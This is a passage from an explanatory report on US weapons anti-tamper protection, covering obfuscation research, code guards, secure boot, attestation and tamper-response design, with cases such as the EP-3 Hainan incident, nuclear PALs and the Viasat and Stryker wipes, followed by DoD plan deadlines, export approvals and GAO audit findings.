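The difference probably comes from the tasks. Names help someone find the relevant code in a thousand-line program, but someone tracing a short function already knows where to look and has to follow each step.

Obfuscating data can have a larger effect. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017), merging variables in C programs cut the rate of students' successful attacks to about one-sixth. In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (2025), Regano, Canavese and colleagues layered several techniques on the same code, as a real product might. They found that measurable properties of the code correlated with an attacker's chance of success. These measurements could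 eventually help a weapons program compare designs without hiring attackers to test each one.

### What professional analysts did differently

In *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues studied professional security testers, who are a better substitute for a foreign weapons laboratory than students in a two-hour session. The testers attacked three commercial applications of about 6,500, 58,000 and 338,000 lines. Each team had 30 days, full time, to defeat a media player's copy protection, forge a software license or generate valid one-time passwords. The researchers also offered members of the public €200 for each of eight small programs they could break.

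The professionals spent much of their effort on preparation. They adapted tools or built new ones, ran protected pieces of a program in isolation, and automated their attacks so that others could repeat them. They kept estimating the work each route would take and chose the easiest. The winner of the public contest, an experienced amateur, did more by hand with existing tools. Some of this difference comes from the programs, because automation saves less work on a program of a hundred lines.

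The companies' testers did not let the researchers record them and gave no figures for the time they spent on each activity. Their reports are therefore better evidence of how professionals work than of how many days a protection lasts.

Both the professionals and the amateur recognized protections they had seen before, even though the protection tool randomized its output. If many US weapons use the same obfuscation tool, a laboratory that has spent two years on one missile may likewise need much less time for the next.

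The amateur broke five of the eight public programs. The three he failed to break all relied on a server for some of their code or checks, while the main protections described for the other five ran on the attacker's own machine. The servers may not be why he failed, though, since he blamed his own setup for a problem with a networking library. In any case, a captured missile can't rely on a friendly server.

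Research on software protection gives planners little further evidence. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 571 papers and found that researchers measure a protection's overhead far more often than its strength. Only about 20 papers included experiments with people, and only three experiments involved professional security experts. Only seven papers both introduced a technique and tested how an opponent might adapt to it. Most researchers also lack access to the best commercial protection tools, so published results may understate the protection a well-funded program can buy.

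The usual criteria for judging a protection are potency, resilience, stealth and cost, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the first three. In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) finds the definitions of these criteria unsatisfactory and proposes eight others, including robustness, concealment and predictability. Better criteria would make studies easier to compare.

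### Code that checks itself

Obfuscation doesn't detect changes, so engineers can add guards, small pieces of code that check the rest of the program while it runs. Suppose part of the missile's program consists of five instructions, which the processor stores as the numbers 12, 7, 30, 5 and 18. The manufacturer adds them up and stores the total, 72. If someone changes the 30 to 31, the guard's sum is 73 and it detects the change. If they also change the 5 to 4, the sum is 72 again and the guard misses both changes.

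A cryptographic hash solves this problem. It turns a program of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a different program with the same value. A hash takes longer to compute than a sum, so some designs accept a weaker check. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) uses a lightweight checksum and protects the program by tying the result to the program's timing and changing state.

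Even with a perfect hash, a guard detects changes only in the memory it reads. If a missile's range limit is a number in a settings table and the guard checks only instructions, the buyer can change the limit without triggering the guard.

How much the guard slows the program depends on how often the guard runs. Suppose the program is 100,000 bytes long, the processor can check 100 million bytes a second, and the seeker updates its aim 100 times a second. One full check takes a millisecond, a tenth of the 10 milliseconds between updates.

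| Schedule | Processor time used | Longest wait before a check finds a change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program at every update | 10% | About 0.01 seconds |
| A tenth of the program at every update | 1% | About 0.1 seconds |
| Whole program once a second | 0.1% | About 1 second |

Under the middle schedule, which otherwise seems a sensible compromise, ten guards that each cover the whole program would bring the overhead back up to 10 percent.

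The greater weakness is that the guard sits in memory with the program, so someone who can rewrite the program's instructions there can usually rewrite the guard too, or replace the stored 72 with the total for the altered program. Bryant and colleagues therefore recommend many guards that check one another, so that an attacker has to disable them all. (They were not neutral, because Atallah had co-written an earlier paper on guards and co-founded Arxan Technologies, where the three worked on the survey.) *SIP Shaker* (2019) says that guards are conspicuous because ordinary programs rarely read their own instructions, and considers obfuscation essential for hiding them. But *VirtSC* (2019) notes that obfuscating a program after adding guards can change the code and make the stored values wrong.

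In the professional study, all the applications had guards, and Ceccato and colleagues concluded that attackers could easily bypass them.

A separate chip can do the same check with its own program and its own copy of the reference value, in memory that the main processor can't write to. An intruder who controls the main processor can then change the missile's program but not the check. The extra chip adds cost, takes up space and reduces flexibility. It must also read the memory that the processor uses, because an intruder could otherwise leave a clean copy for it to check.

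Separate hardware helps less if the values it checks against are stored in the program. *SecureD* (2015) describes a processor that recalculates a checksum for each short block of instructions as it runs them and raises an alarm if the result doesn't match the expected checksum. The expected checksums are part of the program, so a weapon with this design would also need to stop an intruder from replacing a block and its checksum together.

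### Secure boot

Guards look for changes in a program that is already running. Secure boot is meant to keep an altered program from starting in the first place, through a chain of signature checks:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer permanently stores a hash of its public key in the processor chip, along with a small start-up program that nobody can rewrite.
2. When the missile powers on, the start-up program reads the public key and the first piece of replaceable software, called the boot loader. It confirms that the key matches the stored hash and that the boot loader's signature is valid.
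3. The boot loader checks the operating system's signature in the same way and starts it.
4. The operating system checks the tracking program's signature and starts it.

If a check fails, the next stage doesn't run. To make the missile accept an altered tracking program, an attacker needs either a valid signature or a way to defeat one of the earlier checks, the first of which is built into the chip.

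An important advantage of secure boot over encrypted storage is that the key in the missile is public, so a laboratory gains nothing by extracting it. The private key stays with the manufacturer, although anyone who took over the manufacturer's signing system could sign anything.

An old version of the software still has a valid signature even if engineers have since found a dangerous flaw in it. The chip therefore needs a version counter that only goes up, so it can refuse older releases. A flaw in the permanent start-up program is worse, because the manufacturer can't patch it, just as Xilinx couldn't patch Starbleed. Checking the signature and version also takes time, which matters for a missile that has to be ready within seconds.

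Secure boot also checks the software only as it loads. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the tracking program to change the program in working memory, secure boot won't detect it, because the stored copy still has a valid signature. Restarting the missile removes the change but doesn't fix the flaw.

### Attestation

A missile with secure boot can refuse bad software, but the depot can't tell from the outside whether it did. Attestation lets the depot ask. As the missile starts, each stage computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the result to a protected part of the chip. The chip combines each new hash with its existing record:

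new record = hash(old record, new measurement)

Software that starts later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so an altered program can't erase the evidence that it ran.

The depot's computer then sends the missile a random number. The chip signs the record and the number together, using a private key that the missile's software can't read. The computer checks the signature and compares the record with the one that approved software would produce. The random number keeps an intruder from reusing a signed record from an earlier check.

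Unlike secure boot, attestation depends on a private key kept secret inside the missile. A laboratory that extracted the key could forge reports from that missile, or from every missile if they all shared a key. Bryant and colleagues give the same warning about any protective hardware that carries one secret in every unit.

Attestation also shares a limitation with secure boot, since a record made at start-up doesn't include later changes in memory. Ceccato and colleagues argue that checks based on fixed values, such as the stored binary, will remain limited and that new methods need to use information from the running program. Checking a running program is harder because a missile's working data change constantly and the depot has no single correct value to compare them with.

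An attestation report is useful only if someone acts on it. A depot could refuse to load target data into a missile whose record doesn't match. This would keep the altered software from being used, even though attestation didn't prevent the alteration.

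## Deciding what the system does when it detects tampering

Engineers have to decide years in advance what a missile will do when a sensor registers that someone has opened its case. Depot staff who refuse to load target data can reverse that decision the next morning, but they can't intervene once a missile is in an enemy laboratory. The Department of Defense's *What Is Anti-Tamper*, a page on the anti-tamper program's website, defines a response as "an action or a penalty taken upon a detection event". That could include anything from recording the event in a log to setting off an explosive charge.

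Engineers have to plan for the response failing to happen when an enemy opens the missile, and for it happening when nobody has touched the missile. A more severe response leaves the enemy with less, but it also makes a false alarm more damaging.

### From a log entry to an explosive

| Response | What it protects | Can the owner reverse it? | Effect on maintenance | Risk to crews and technicians |
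|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Nothing directly, but the owner learns which units to distrust | Nothing to reverse | Someone has to read the log | None |
| Alert | Nothing directly, but the owner can change keys or tactics early | Yes | Staff have to investigate each alert | Distraction, if it reaches a crew in flight |
| Degrade | The most valuable features | Usually | Technicians may mistake the response for a fault | The crew may rely on a feature that has stopped working |
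| Lock | Use of the weapon | Yes, with the right code | The depot has to hold and guard the codes | The weapon may be unavailable in combat |
| Zeroize | Everything encrypted with the erased keys | Yes, if the keys also exist elsewhere | Technicians have to reload the keys | Loss of a secure radio or a weapon when the crew needs it |
| Destroy | The component and the secrets inside it | No | The depot has to replace parts and handle them specially | Injury, if the mechanism is violent |

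A record of tampering helps only if the owner gets the unit back, for example when a foreign customer returns a missile for servicing and its log shows an unexplained opening. The department's anti-tamper directive makes the under secretary for policy responsible for changing international policy in response to such events, so a log entry could affect what the United States sells that customer next. An alert reaches the owner sooner but needs a connection, which a captured missile in a shielded room won't have.

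If the invented missile degrades itself by switching to a simpler tracking algorithm without warning, a pilot may fire it at a target that it can no longer tell from a decoy. A warning could prevent this, but it would also alert a laboratory tampering with the missile that it had set off a sensor.

Locking and zeroizing both stop the missile from working, but a locked missile still contains its keys, and the laboratory can keep looking for them. Zeroizing erases the keys and leaves only the encrypted software. The erasure has to finish before an attacker can interrupt it. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, the command device that an aide carries behind the US president is thick because designers feared that an explosive jet moving at 8,000 meters a second could disable its protection. The extra thickness may give the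 alarm circuit time to erase the codes.

Erasing keys does not protect a secret that is in the hardware itself. The invented missile's custom radar chip has the same circuits with or without a key, so a program can hide them only by coating the chip or destroying it.

Some components damage themselves beyond reconstruction after use or when exposed to certain environments. Huber and Scott warn that a technician at a repair depot may have difficulty removing a cover "if an explosive is primed and ready to erupt". Nuclear weapons have a separate code that turns off the tamper protection for authorized maintenance. An enemy could steal these codes, so the devices that hold them need similar protection.

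Destruction can also be incomplete. In tests of a control device carried aboard US airborne command posts, chip fragments a millimeter across survived the device's protective explosion. Programmers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimeter apart on the chip.

For most conventional weapons, zeroization looks like the best of the severe responses. It is fast, it doesn't injure anyone, and the owner can undo it by reloading the keys. But it protects only what engineers have already encrypted. The crew of an American surveillance aircraft discovered this limit in 2001.

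### The EP-3 on Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E about 70 nautical miles from Hainan Island. The fighter broke in half, and its pilot died. The EP-3E fell about 14,000 feet before its pilot regained full control and landed at a Chinese military airfield, with 24 people and a large amount of secret equipment on board.

The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) puts the time between the EP-3's collision and its landing at about 40 minutes. The timeline in the U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* puts it at 29 minutes, with about 26 more on the ground before the crew left the aircraft. The assessment is a Top Secret report from July 2001 that became public through Edward Snowden's leak, not declassification.

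The aircraft had no shredder, and its fire axe was a dull hatchet 16 inches long. The crew tore up paper by hand, stretched cassette tapes and stamped on laptops. Someone used a metal box of code material to smash equipment until the box sprang open and scattered its contents. One officer threw material out of a hatch while three others held on to him. In the rush, the crew also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists.

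The crew mostly damaged screens and controls, which were easy to reach, while the more sensitive tuners and signal processors survived. Someone threw a computer containing signal-processing software onto the deck, but when testers later repeated this in a laboratory, the hard drive was undamaged. The crew put a laptop with another set of analysis tools in the galley intact because they expected to come down in the sea. The assessors concluded that China had probably copied both machines.

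The encryption equipment fared much better. The crew threw out about 95 percent of the sensitive keys and codebooks and zeroized all 16 encryption devices left on board, overwriting their memory several times. The assessment describes this process as completely effective. Within 15 hours, the United States had replaced every exposed key except one used to authenticate GPS data. That key had 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace.

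The assessment rated the damage from the lost encryption equipment and the damage to overall US eavesdropping on China as low. It rated the damage to tactical eavesdropping as medium, meaning significant but recoverable "with concerted effort". These ratings assumed that China would exploit everything it could. By July 2001, US intelligence had detected no resulting changes in Chinese communications.

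The assessors attributed much of the difference to design. Designers of encryption devices assume an enemy will eventually get one, so they make secrecy depend on a key that normally changes every day. The secrecy of the eavesdropping equipment depended on the crew destroying it in time. A redacted official report found no fault with the crew and gave no damage assessment, according to CBS News. The leaked report called the crew's protection of secrets poor overall but blamed inadequate training. Only one of the 24 crew members had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill.

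The Hainan incident strongly supports encrypting the laptops, which the assessors considered promising, but it gives weaker support for a fully automatic response. If a sensor had erased every key when the aircraft went into its dive, the crew might not have been able to send the distress call they made over a secure satellite link eight minutes after the collision, or their later report over the same link that they had landed. A single switch that let the crew erase everything would have suited them better than either an axe or a sensor.

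A captured missile has no crew to press the switch, so the case for an automatic response is much stronger there.

### Lockout and disablement in nuclear weapons

The US military's longest experience with weapons that disable themselves is with nuclear ones. Around 1961, engineers began developing the permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. The military adopted PALs slowly, and twenty years later about half the US nuclear warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks.

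A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. Someone entering one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. With a hypothetical limit of five attempts, the chance of guessing correctly would be 1 in 2,000. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a public reference site, lists a later version of one early PAL that allowed a limited number of tries and then locked until someone reset it. More advanced types also limited the number of tries, and according to published accounts, some of them left the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilt it.

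The *Nuclear Surety* chapter of a Department of Defense handbook describes two further systems. Command disablement lets a person make the warhead inoperable without violence. Active protection senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. Neither system is on every US nuclear weapon.

The two systems suit different emergencies. Soldiers who are about to lose a weapon can disable it themselves, but a weapon that has already been stolen has to respond on its own. Anderson's chapter describes the assumption that a government willing to steal a shipment of bombs would also sacrifice some of them, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. The same assumption applies to a government that has bought twenty missiles, so a response that works on nineteen of them may not be enough.

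A self-disabling mechanism is also a hazard. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a safety manual, calls use control and safety "inseparable" and requires engineers to check that each use-control design meets the safety requirements.

Conventional programs can't simply copy these arrangements. A nuclear weapon that disables itself by mistake in storage is an expensive nuisance, but an air-to-air missile that does so in a dogfight can get the pilot killed. There are also more conventional missiles, and far more people handle them, with less supervision. Even nuclear designers had to allow for mistakes, and some later devices let staff recover from false alarms by changing the codes in the field. The official descriptions don't include the frequency of these false alarms.

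### Triggering the response on purpose

A tamper response gives a weapon a built-in way to stop working. An opponent who doesn't care about the weapon's secrets may want to trigger that response, preferably in every unit at once.

There is no well-documented public case of this happening to a weapon, but attackers have done something similar to civilian equipment. On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat stopped working in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders reached the part of the network used to manage the modems and sent legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Connections declined gradually at first, then fell much further over about 45 minutes.

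The attackers used ordinary management functions and did not set off a tamper response, so this was not an anti-tamper failure. Viasat found no evidence that anyone had altered the modems' software, but the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, who took apart one of the affected modems, told the journalist Andrea Valentino that its main memory contained only "garbage" and that the attackers had installed destructive software. In both accounts, the attackers reached the modems through the network used to manage them.

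The damage spread beyond Ukraine. Valentino cites a Johns Hopkins University study which found that a fifth of the wind turbines that the manufacturer Enercon operated in Germany could no longer be controlled remotely, possibly as an unintended side effect. A military tamper response could have similar side effects if it erased a key that other equipment also needed.

A factory reset could fully restore the Viasat modems, but the company still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker for many customers. A tamper response that is reversible in principle may also be very slow to reverse when the equipment is spread across a continent or a war zone.

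A more recent attack is closer to zeroization. In March 2026, attackers remotely erased data from many employee devices at Stryker, a US medical technology company. *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (ThaiCERT, 2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber emergency team, reports no evidence of malware. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the attackers used Intune, a Microsoft tool for managing company devices. The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. If the source is right, they erased Stryker's data with remote wiping, a feature companies use to protect data on lost or stolen phones.

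Even if a laboratory never recovers the algorithm from a captured missile, it may find a message that makes the other missiles erase their keys.

### Losing one unit or all of them

Suppose a service has 1,000 missiles, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of erasing its keys by mistake. On average, it loses the use of one missile a year:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

If the false alarms are independent, the service loses no missiles in about 37 percent of years and five or more in about 0.4 percent. Over 20 years it can expect to lose 20 missiles, or 2 percent of the fleet, and can replace them with spares.

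Now suppose a shared command can also erase the keys in every missile, and there is a 0.1 percent chance per year that an intruder manages to send it. The average loss from this is also one missile a year, but the pattern is completely different:

| | Independent false alarms | Shared command |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | 1 missile | 1 missile |
| Chance of losing none in a year | 37% | 99.9% |
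| Chance of losing all 1,000 at once within 20 years | Effectively zero | About 2% |

A manager who compared only the averages would treat the two risks as equal. The yearly probability is also misleading for a deliberate attack, because an opponent with access to the command would probably wait until the first day of a war to use it.

Accidental losses can also happen together. If every missile in a production batch has a battery that fails in extreme cold, one cold night could disable hundreds of them.

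Dividing the fleet reduces the worst case. If each of 20 groups of 50 missiles has its own command key, an intruder who steals one key can disable only 50 missiles. This does not help if one computer holds all 20 keys.

### Reducing the risk of a mass shutdown

The surest way to prevent a shared command from disabling the fleet is to leave that command out of the design. Engineers can connect the erasing circuit only to sensors inside the sealed housing, so no outside message can set it off. An opponent would then have to trigger the circuit in each missile separately. The drawback is that the owner can't erase a missile that it knows an enemy has taken but hasn't opened yet. This probably gives up little protection, since a careful enemy would shield the missile from radio signals anyway. But the sensors must work, because the owner has no other way to trigger the erasure.

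Requiring several independent conditions reduces false alarms. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a rough flight, the chance of both is one in a million, as long as the same vibration doesn't set off both. Nuclear weapons similarly use two independent switches to prevent accidental arming, and a wrong signal leaves a switch locked in its safe position. For tamper detection, however, requiring both sensors also lets more intrusions go undetected. If each sensor catches 95 percent of intrusions, requiring both catches only about 90 percent. A program can recover some of that protection by letting either sensor alone lock the missile and requiring both before the missile erases anything.

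A recoverable response limits the damage from any trigger, but recovery takes time and people. Suppose a technician needs two hours to reload the keys in one missile. Twenty technicians working ten hours a day would need ten days to restore all 1,000, which could be too long in a war. Recovery also requires keeping a copy of the keys, which a spy could steal. A laboratory can store the encrypted software from a zeroized missile for years and read it if it ever gets those keys. Thoroughly destroying the memory chip would prevent this.

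Requiring human confirmation can guard any shared command the program keeps. After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended requiring more than one administrator to approve high-impact actions, according to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026), a notice from an association of blood banks. Confirmation is useless inside an enemy laboratory because everyone there wants the secrets to survive. Even before capture, waiting for confirmation may give the enemy time to copy what the owner wanted to erase.

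Extra approvers may also add less security than expected, because people relax when they know others are checking. If five people each had a one in ten chance of missing a mistake, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times, but that assumes they work independently. In 2007, a US military aircraft flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that its crew didn't know were live, after everyone who should have caught the error had skipped or neglected a check.

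Engineers can also separate the secrets from the functions needed to fight. If the invented missile's advanced tracking algorithm has its own key, a false alarm can erase that key and leave a simpler algorithm, the motor and the fins working. An opponent who set off the tamper response in every missile would then face weaker missiles instead of useless ones, as long as the pilots knew about the change. But an enemy who captured one would have a missile that still worked well enough to fire or to test jammers on. The separation is easier in a radio, which can lose its keys and still transmit without encryption. The EP-3E's crew called for help on an open distress frequency, which needed no keys.

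## Testing the protection, approving exports and covering the fleet

A tamper response that looks sound in the design may fail on a real missile, for example because a sensor is in the wrong place. The Defense Department therefore has programs submit their anti-tamper plans in stages, while the design can still change, and has people outside the program test the finished protection. It is hard to find out how many weapons have gone through this process, and most of the public evidence comes from audits GAO published in 2004 and 2008.

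### When the plans are due

A major weapon program has to pass three decision points. Milestone A lets it mature its technology, Milestone B lets it begin full development, and Milestone C lets it begin production. Engineers also hold a preliminary design review of the overall design, and a critical design review once the design is detailed enough to build. The Department of Defense's *Program Protection Plan Evaluation Criteria* (2014) tied the anti-tamper plan to these events, and a pamphlet from the U.S. Air Force (2013) listed what a program should deliver at each one:

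| Point in the program | What the program delivers |
|---|---|
| Milestone A | Anti-tamper concept, with a technical approach and a first cost estimate |
| Before the preliminary design review, around Milestone B | Initial plan, with an updated CPI list and the chosen protections |
| Before the critical design review | Final plan, with the detailed design and the test procedures |
| Milestone C | Test report |

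Under the 2014 criteria, the executive agent had to receive a program's anti-tamper plan at least 105 days before each milestone. The Air Force had recommended 120 days but let most of its programs wait until 60. Reviewers treated a missing plan as a critical fault in the program's wider protection plan, unless the executive agent had agreed in writing that the program didn't need an anti-tamper plan yet.

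Both documents are more than ten years old, but the current rules for arms sales keep the most important deadline. Under DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, the executive agent still approves the final plan before the critical design review. (DSCA is the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages sales of weapons to other governments.)

Under guidelines attached to DSCA's *Statement of Anti-Tamper (AT) Measures in the Letter of Offer and Acceptance* (2000), programs were to record in the plan how long the protection should delay an enemy, and how much time and money a redesign would take if the enemy got the technology anyway. The Department of Defense's 2015 directive lists a protection level, a description of the design, an evaluation plan and a plan for managing keys as the required contents, but not the length of the delay.

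### Who tests the finished protection

Testing has two parts. In validation, evaluators judge whether the design would achieve its purpose, such as whether erasing the key would make the invented missile's tracking algorithm unreadable. In verification, they check that the protections work as specified, such as whether the key disappears when someone opens the housing. According to GAO's 2008 audit, a team with members from across the department did both at the time.

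The 2000 guidelines required a third party to test actual or representative components and called for American experts to try to exploit the weapon. Under the 2015 directive, each military department or agency runs evaluations independent of the program, following the executive agent's guidance. The services originally had to pay for these tests. By 2019, the U.S. Air Force's budget for the executive agent covered evaluations for all the department's acquisition programs, which gives a program less reason to save money on testing.

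The evaluators are independent of the program manager, but they may work for the same service that wants to field the weapon. They probably also have much less time than an enemy would. If a team fails to break into a missile in three months, that is weak evidence that a foreign laboratory would fail in three years.

### What must happen before a foreign sale

The rules are most explicit for exports. DSCA requires these steps for a weapon that contains CPI:

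1. If the weapon has no approved anti-tamper plan, the program office submits one at least 60 days before the planned sale offer.
2. The executive agent approves the plan in writing. Until then, the United States can't make the offer.
3. The agency handling the sale certifies that it has met the anti-tamper requirements, and includes the cost of maintaining the protection in the offer.
4. Evaluators finish testing the protection 60 days before the hardware leaves.
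5. The executive agent confirms in writing that the test results are satisfactory. Only then can the weapon go abroad.

The offer requires an approved plan but not a successful test, so the United States can agree to sell a missile before anyone has tested its protection. If the protection then failed its test, the executive agent would have to block a shipment another government was already expecting. This could put a lot of pressure on the evaluators, although there is no public case of it.

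These rules built on earlier ones. In 2005, DSCA required the agency handling a sale to coordinate with the executive agent before proposing to transfer anything with CPI. The 2000 guidelines also warned that a foreign customer might have to leave some repairs to a US government or contractor facility. If a customer's unauthorized repair triggered the protection, the United States would regard the repair as a hostile attempt at reverse engineering, and the warranty would be void. The sale offer has to state any such limits so that the buyer knows about them before signing.

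### What protection cost four programs

The 2004 audit is the best public source on what anti-tamper protection costs an individual program. GAO did not name the programs, but it reported these figures:

| Program | Cost | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade that included a receiver | Estimated $31 million more in total unit cost, a 10 percent rise | The largest buyer might not be able to afford the planned number |
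| Program with too small a budget | Estimated $56 million budget increase, or 10 percent | The manager was waiting for separate funding before adding protection |
| Program that changed its contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 for each later unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| Program with two critical technologies | Estimated $87 million, half of it for testing | Protection only if the weapon is exported, and perhaps five years of work |

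The $31 million is presumably the total increase for all units, since if it is 10 percent of the original cost, that cost was about $310 million.

The contractor for the third program first estimated $35 million, but the program office did not approve all the techniques the contractor suggested. It is unclear whether the original proposal was excessive or the cheaper one inadequate. The cost per unit also matters more as production grows. At $3,372 each, protecting the first thousand later units would cost about $3.4 million, and spending on later units would exceed the initial $12.5 million after about 3,700 of them.

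The fourth program expected to spend more than $43 million on testing alone, so a manager who budgeted only for coatings and encryption could lack the money to test whether they worked.

International programs can cost even more, partly because the American and foreign versions may need different techniques. One program had already been delayed 60 days while its contractor estimated the cost of the protection.

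These figures are a rough guide at best. They date from 2003, and most are estimates. Officials told GAO that they had trouble separating anti-tamper costs from other development and production costs, and the department had not systematically collected cost data across its programs.

### Why adding protection late costs more

If the engineers designing the invented missile know from the start that they will coat the seeker's circuit board, they can leave room for the coating and add a metal path to carry away the heat. If they learn of the requirement when the missile is nearly ready for production, they may have to redesign the board and the housing, then repeat the vibration and flight tests, even though the coating itself costs about the same.

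Several programs in the 2004 audit had problems of this kind. In one, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system. The coating made the system malfunction, and nobody discovered the problems until just before production. The program got a temporary waiver to hold an early development test without the coating, so the test revealed little about the version it intended to field.

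Another program could not copy the techniques of a similar program, so it tried a general-purpose coating, which also caused malfunctions. A national laboratory then suggested a solution that melted key components. The contractor finally developed a new coating and other protections that worked.

A third program needed to protect miniature internal parts with a technique that was still in development. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002, but by the time of the audit the expected date was 2006, and officials weren't sure it would suit their system. In the meantime, the program got permission to have US military personnel guard the equipment abroad, including by locking it in a room that foreign nationals couldn't freely enter. Department officials considered this less reliable than anti-tamper protection, and it doesn't protect equipment that an enemy captures.

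GAO pointed out in 2008 that adding stronger protection after a first attempt proves too weak can also harm a weapon's performance. None of these cases compares the cost of adding the same protection early and late, so they don't show how much a program saves by starting early. The explanation for why late protection costs more is still convincing, and department officials agreed that early planning was cheaper.

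### The same technology with and without protection

An intelligence official told GAO for the 2004 audit that two services had used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. An enemy that captured the other service's weapon might have learned how to exploit both. The services eventually protected both systems, but the official thought the same thing could happen again.

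No office had a complete enough view to prevent it. In 2001 the department asked programs whether they had critical technologies and were protecting them, but some didn't reply, and nobody checked the answers from those that did. The executive agent had no plans to update the information. The program that thought only classified technologies needed protection estimated that US forces had lost 30 of its systems in military operations, and the department had reported that their technology was a target for reverse engineering.

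The 2008 audit found similar gaps. One program had identified CPI in its system, while the program for a similar system in another service had identified none and had no plans for protection. Contractors who worked for several services asked why one service was protecting a technology that another didn't consider critical.

This was partly because the services used the same terms differently. The executive agent counted all critical technologies as CPI, but the Army counted only state-of-the-art ones. The Navy included software in CPI and put hardware under critical technologies. Even a perfect list of every program's CPI would therefore have left out some technologies that needed protection.

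Programs also lacked reliable information about the threat. One program received several intelligence assessments that sometimes contradicted one another, and it had to decide which to believe. The disagreements programs reported were typically about how well foreign countries could reverse engineer a weapon. That judgment is central to deciding how much protection to buy, and a program that gets it wrong risks leaving its technology exposed or paying for protection it doesn't need. A Defense Intelligence Agency group that could provide assessments completed none for about six months in 2006, and one program waited six to nine months for its assessment.

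The Navy was building a shared database so that programs could see what others had identified as critical. In 2008, the Navy and the Army were contributing to it, but two important organizations were not:

- **Missile Defense Agency.** Its information had a higher classification than the database could hold, and it would not contribute unless the department required everyone to. It did use the database to check its own lists against those of other programs.
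- **Air Force.** Some of its commands had not agreed to take part, even though the Air Force was the department's executive agent for anti-tamper.

Some programs may have gone without independent evaluation. Officials in one program thought that following the National Security Agency's rules for securing information systems would be enough, and had not coordinated with an anti-tamper evaluation team. Service and program officials also told GAO that reviewers didn't always ask about anti-tamper protection when deciding whether a program could proceed.

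### What the audits could establish

Both audits relied on documents and interviews, and GAO did not assess in 2008 whether the programs had enough protection. The 2008 audit would therefore not have detected a program that followed every rule but whose weapon a foreign laboratory could open in a week.

The samples were also small. For the 2004 audit, GAO collected information from 17 programs, 12 of which reported critical technologies, and studied six in depth. For the 2008 audit, it interviewed officials from 14 program offices. Seven of these were considering or using anti-tamper protection, and the other seven were not on the department's lists of programs doing so.

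GAO's audits are good evidence that serious gaps existed, but not of how common they were. GAO chose the programs it studied most closely to cover different types of weapons and stages of development, so it could not estimate the share of all US weapons that lacked protection. The department had suggested many of these programs, which might have made protection look better than it was.

### What the department changed

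The department accepted four of the five recommendations from 2004 and partly accepted the fifth, which called for a central review of critical technologies. It proposed a standard process for identifying them instead. GAO considered this an improvement but not enough, because two programs could still reach different conclusions about the same technology. The department also acknowledged that the executive agent's funding was "sufficient only to provide the most basic research, development, and implementation".

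In 2008 the department agreed to provide more tools for managers, but rejected the recommendation for department-wide direction. GAO and the department eventually resolved three of the five earlier recommendations through the instruction on CPI issued that July, and GAO closed both of the later ones as implemented:

| Audit | Recommendation | Final status and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Collect and centrally review lists of critical technologies | Implemented, because the 2008 instruction provided for a database |
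| 2004 | Help managers identify critical technologies | Implemented, because the instruction required training |
| 2004 | Identify costs and techniques early | Implemented, because the instruction required procedures for identifying CPI early |
| 2004 | Monitor the value of general-purpose techniques and the effectiveness of tools | Not implemented, because the department funded only a single study |
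| 2004 | Analyze whether the organization and its resources were adequate | Not implemented, because the department relied on its normal budget process |
| 2008 | Issue department-wide direction | Implemented, because the department was writing a manual |
| 2008 | Give managers more tools | Implemented, because the department issued guidelines and created a two-day course |

"Implemented" overstates what was done on some of these recommendations. Identifying CPI early is only a first step toward knowing what its protection will cost. When GAO accepted the manual as a reason to close the 2008 recommendation, the department was still preparing it and expected to finish by October 2013. The two recommendations the department did not carry out would have helped it learn whether its techniques worked and whether it was spending enough on them.

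Coverage probably improved. By October 2013, the U.S. Air Force was storing its anti-tamper plans in the shared database, which also held plans from other services. The 2014 criteria asked programs for evidence that they had entered their approved critical program information (CPI). It is unclear whether the Missile Defense Agency ever joined.

The 2015 directive requires a department-wide comparison of anti-tamper plans, which is close to the central review GAO had asked for 11 years earlier. But the comparison may still miss a program that wrongly decides it has no CPI and so never writes a plan.

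### Later audits

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) released a redacted report from July 2010 on how the Army protected CPI in a battlefield communications network. The inspectors found that the Army had a good process for identifying CPI but did not coordinate its protection efforts well. Program officials knew they should protect shared technologies consistently, but some had reservations about the security of the data. The inspectors recommended that the department develop policy on anti-tamper protection and decide who should host the shared database. The network was the first of three planned case studies. It had no foreign involvement, so the report offers no evidence about export approvals.

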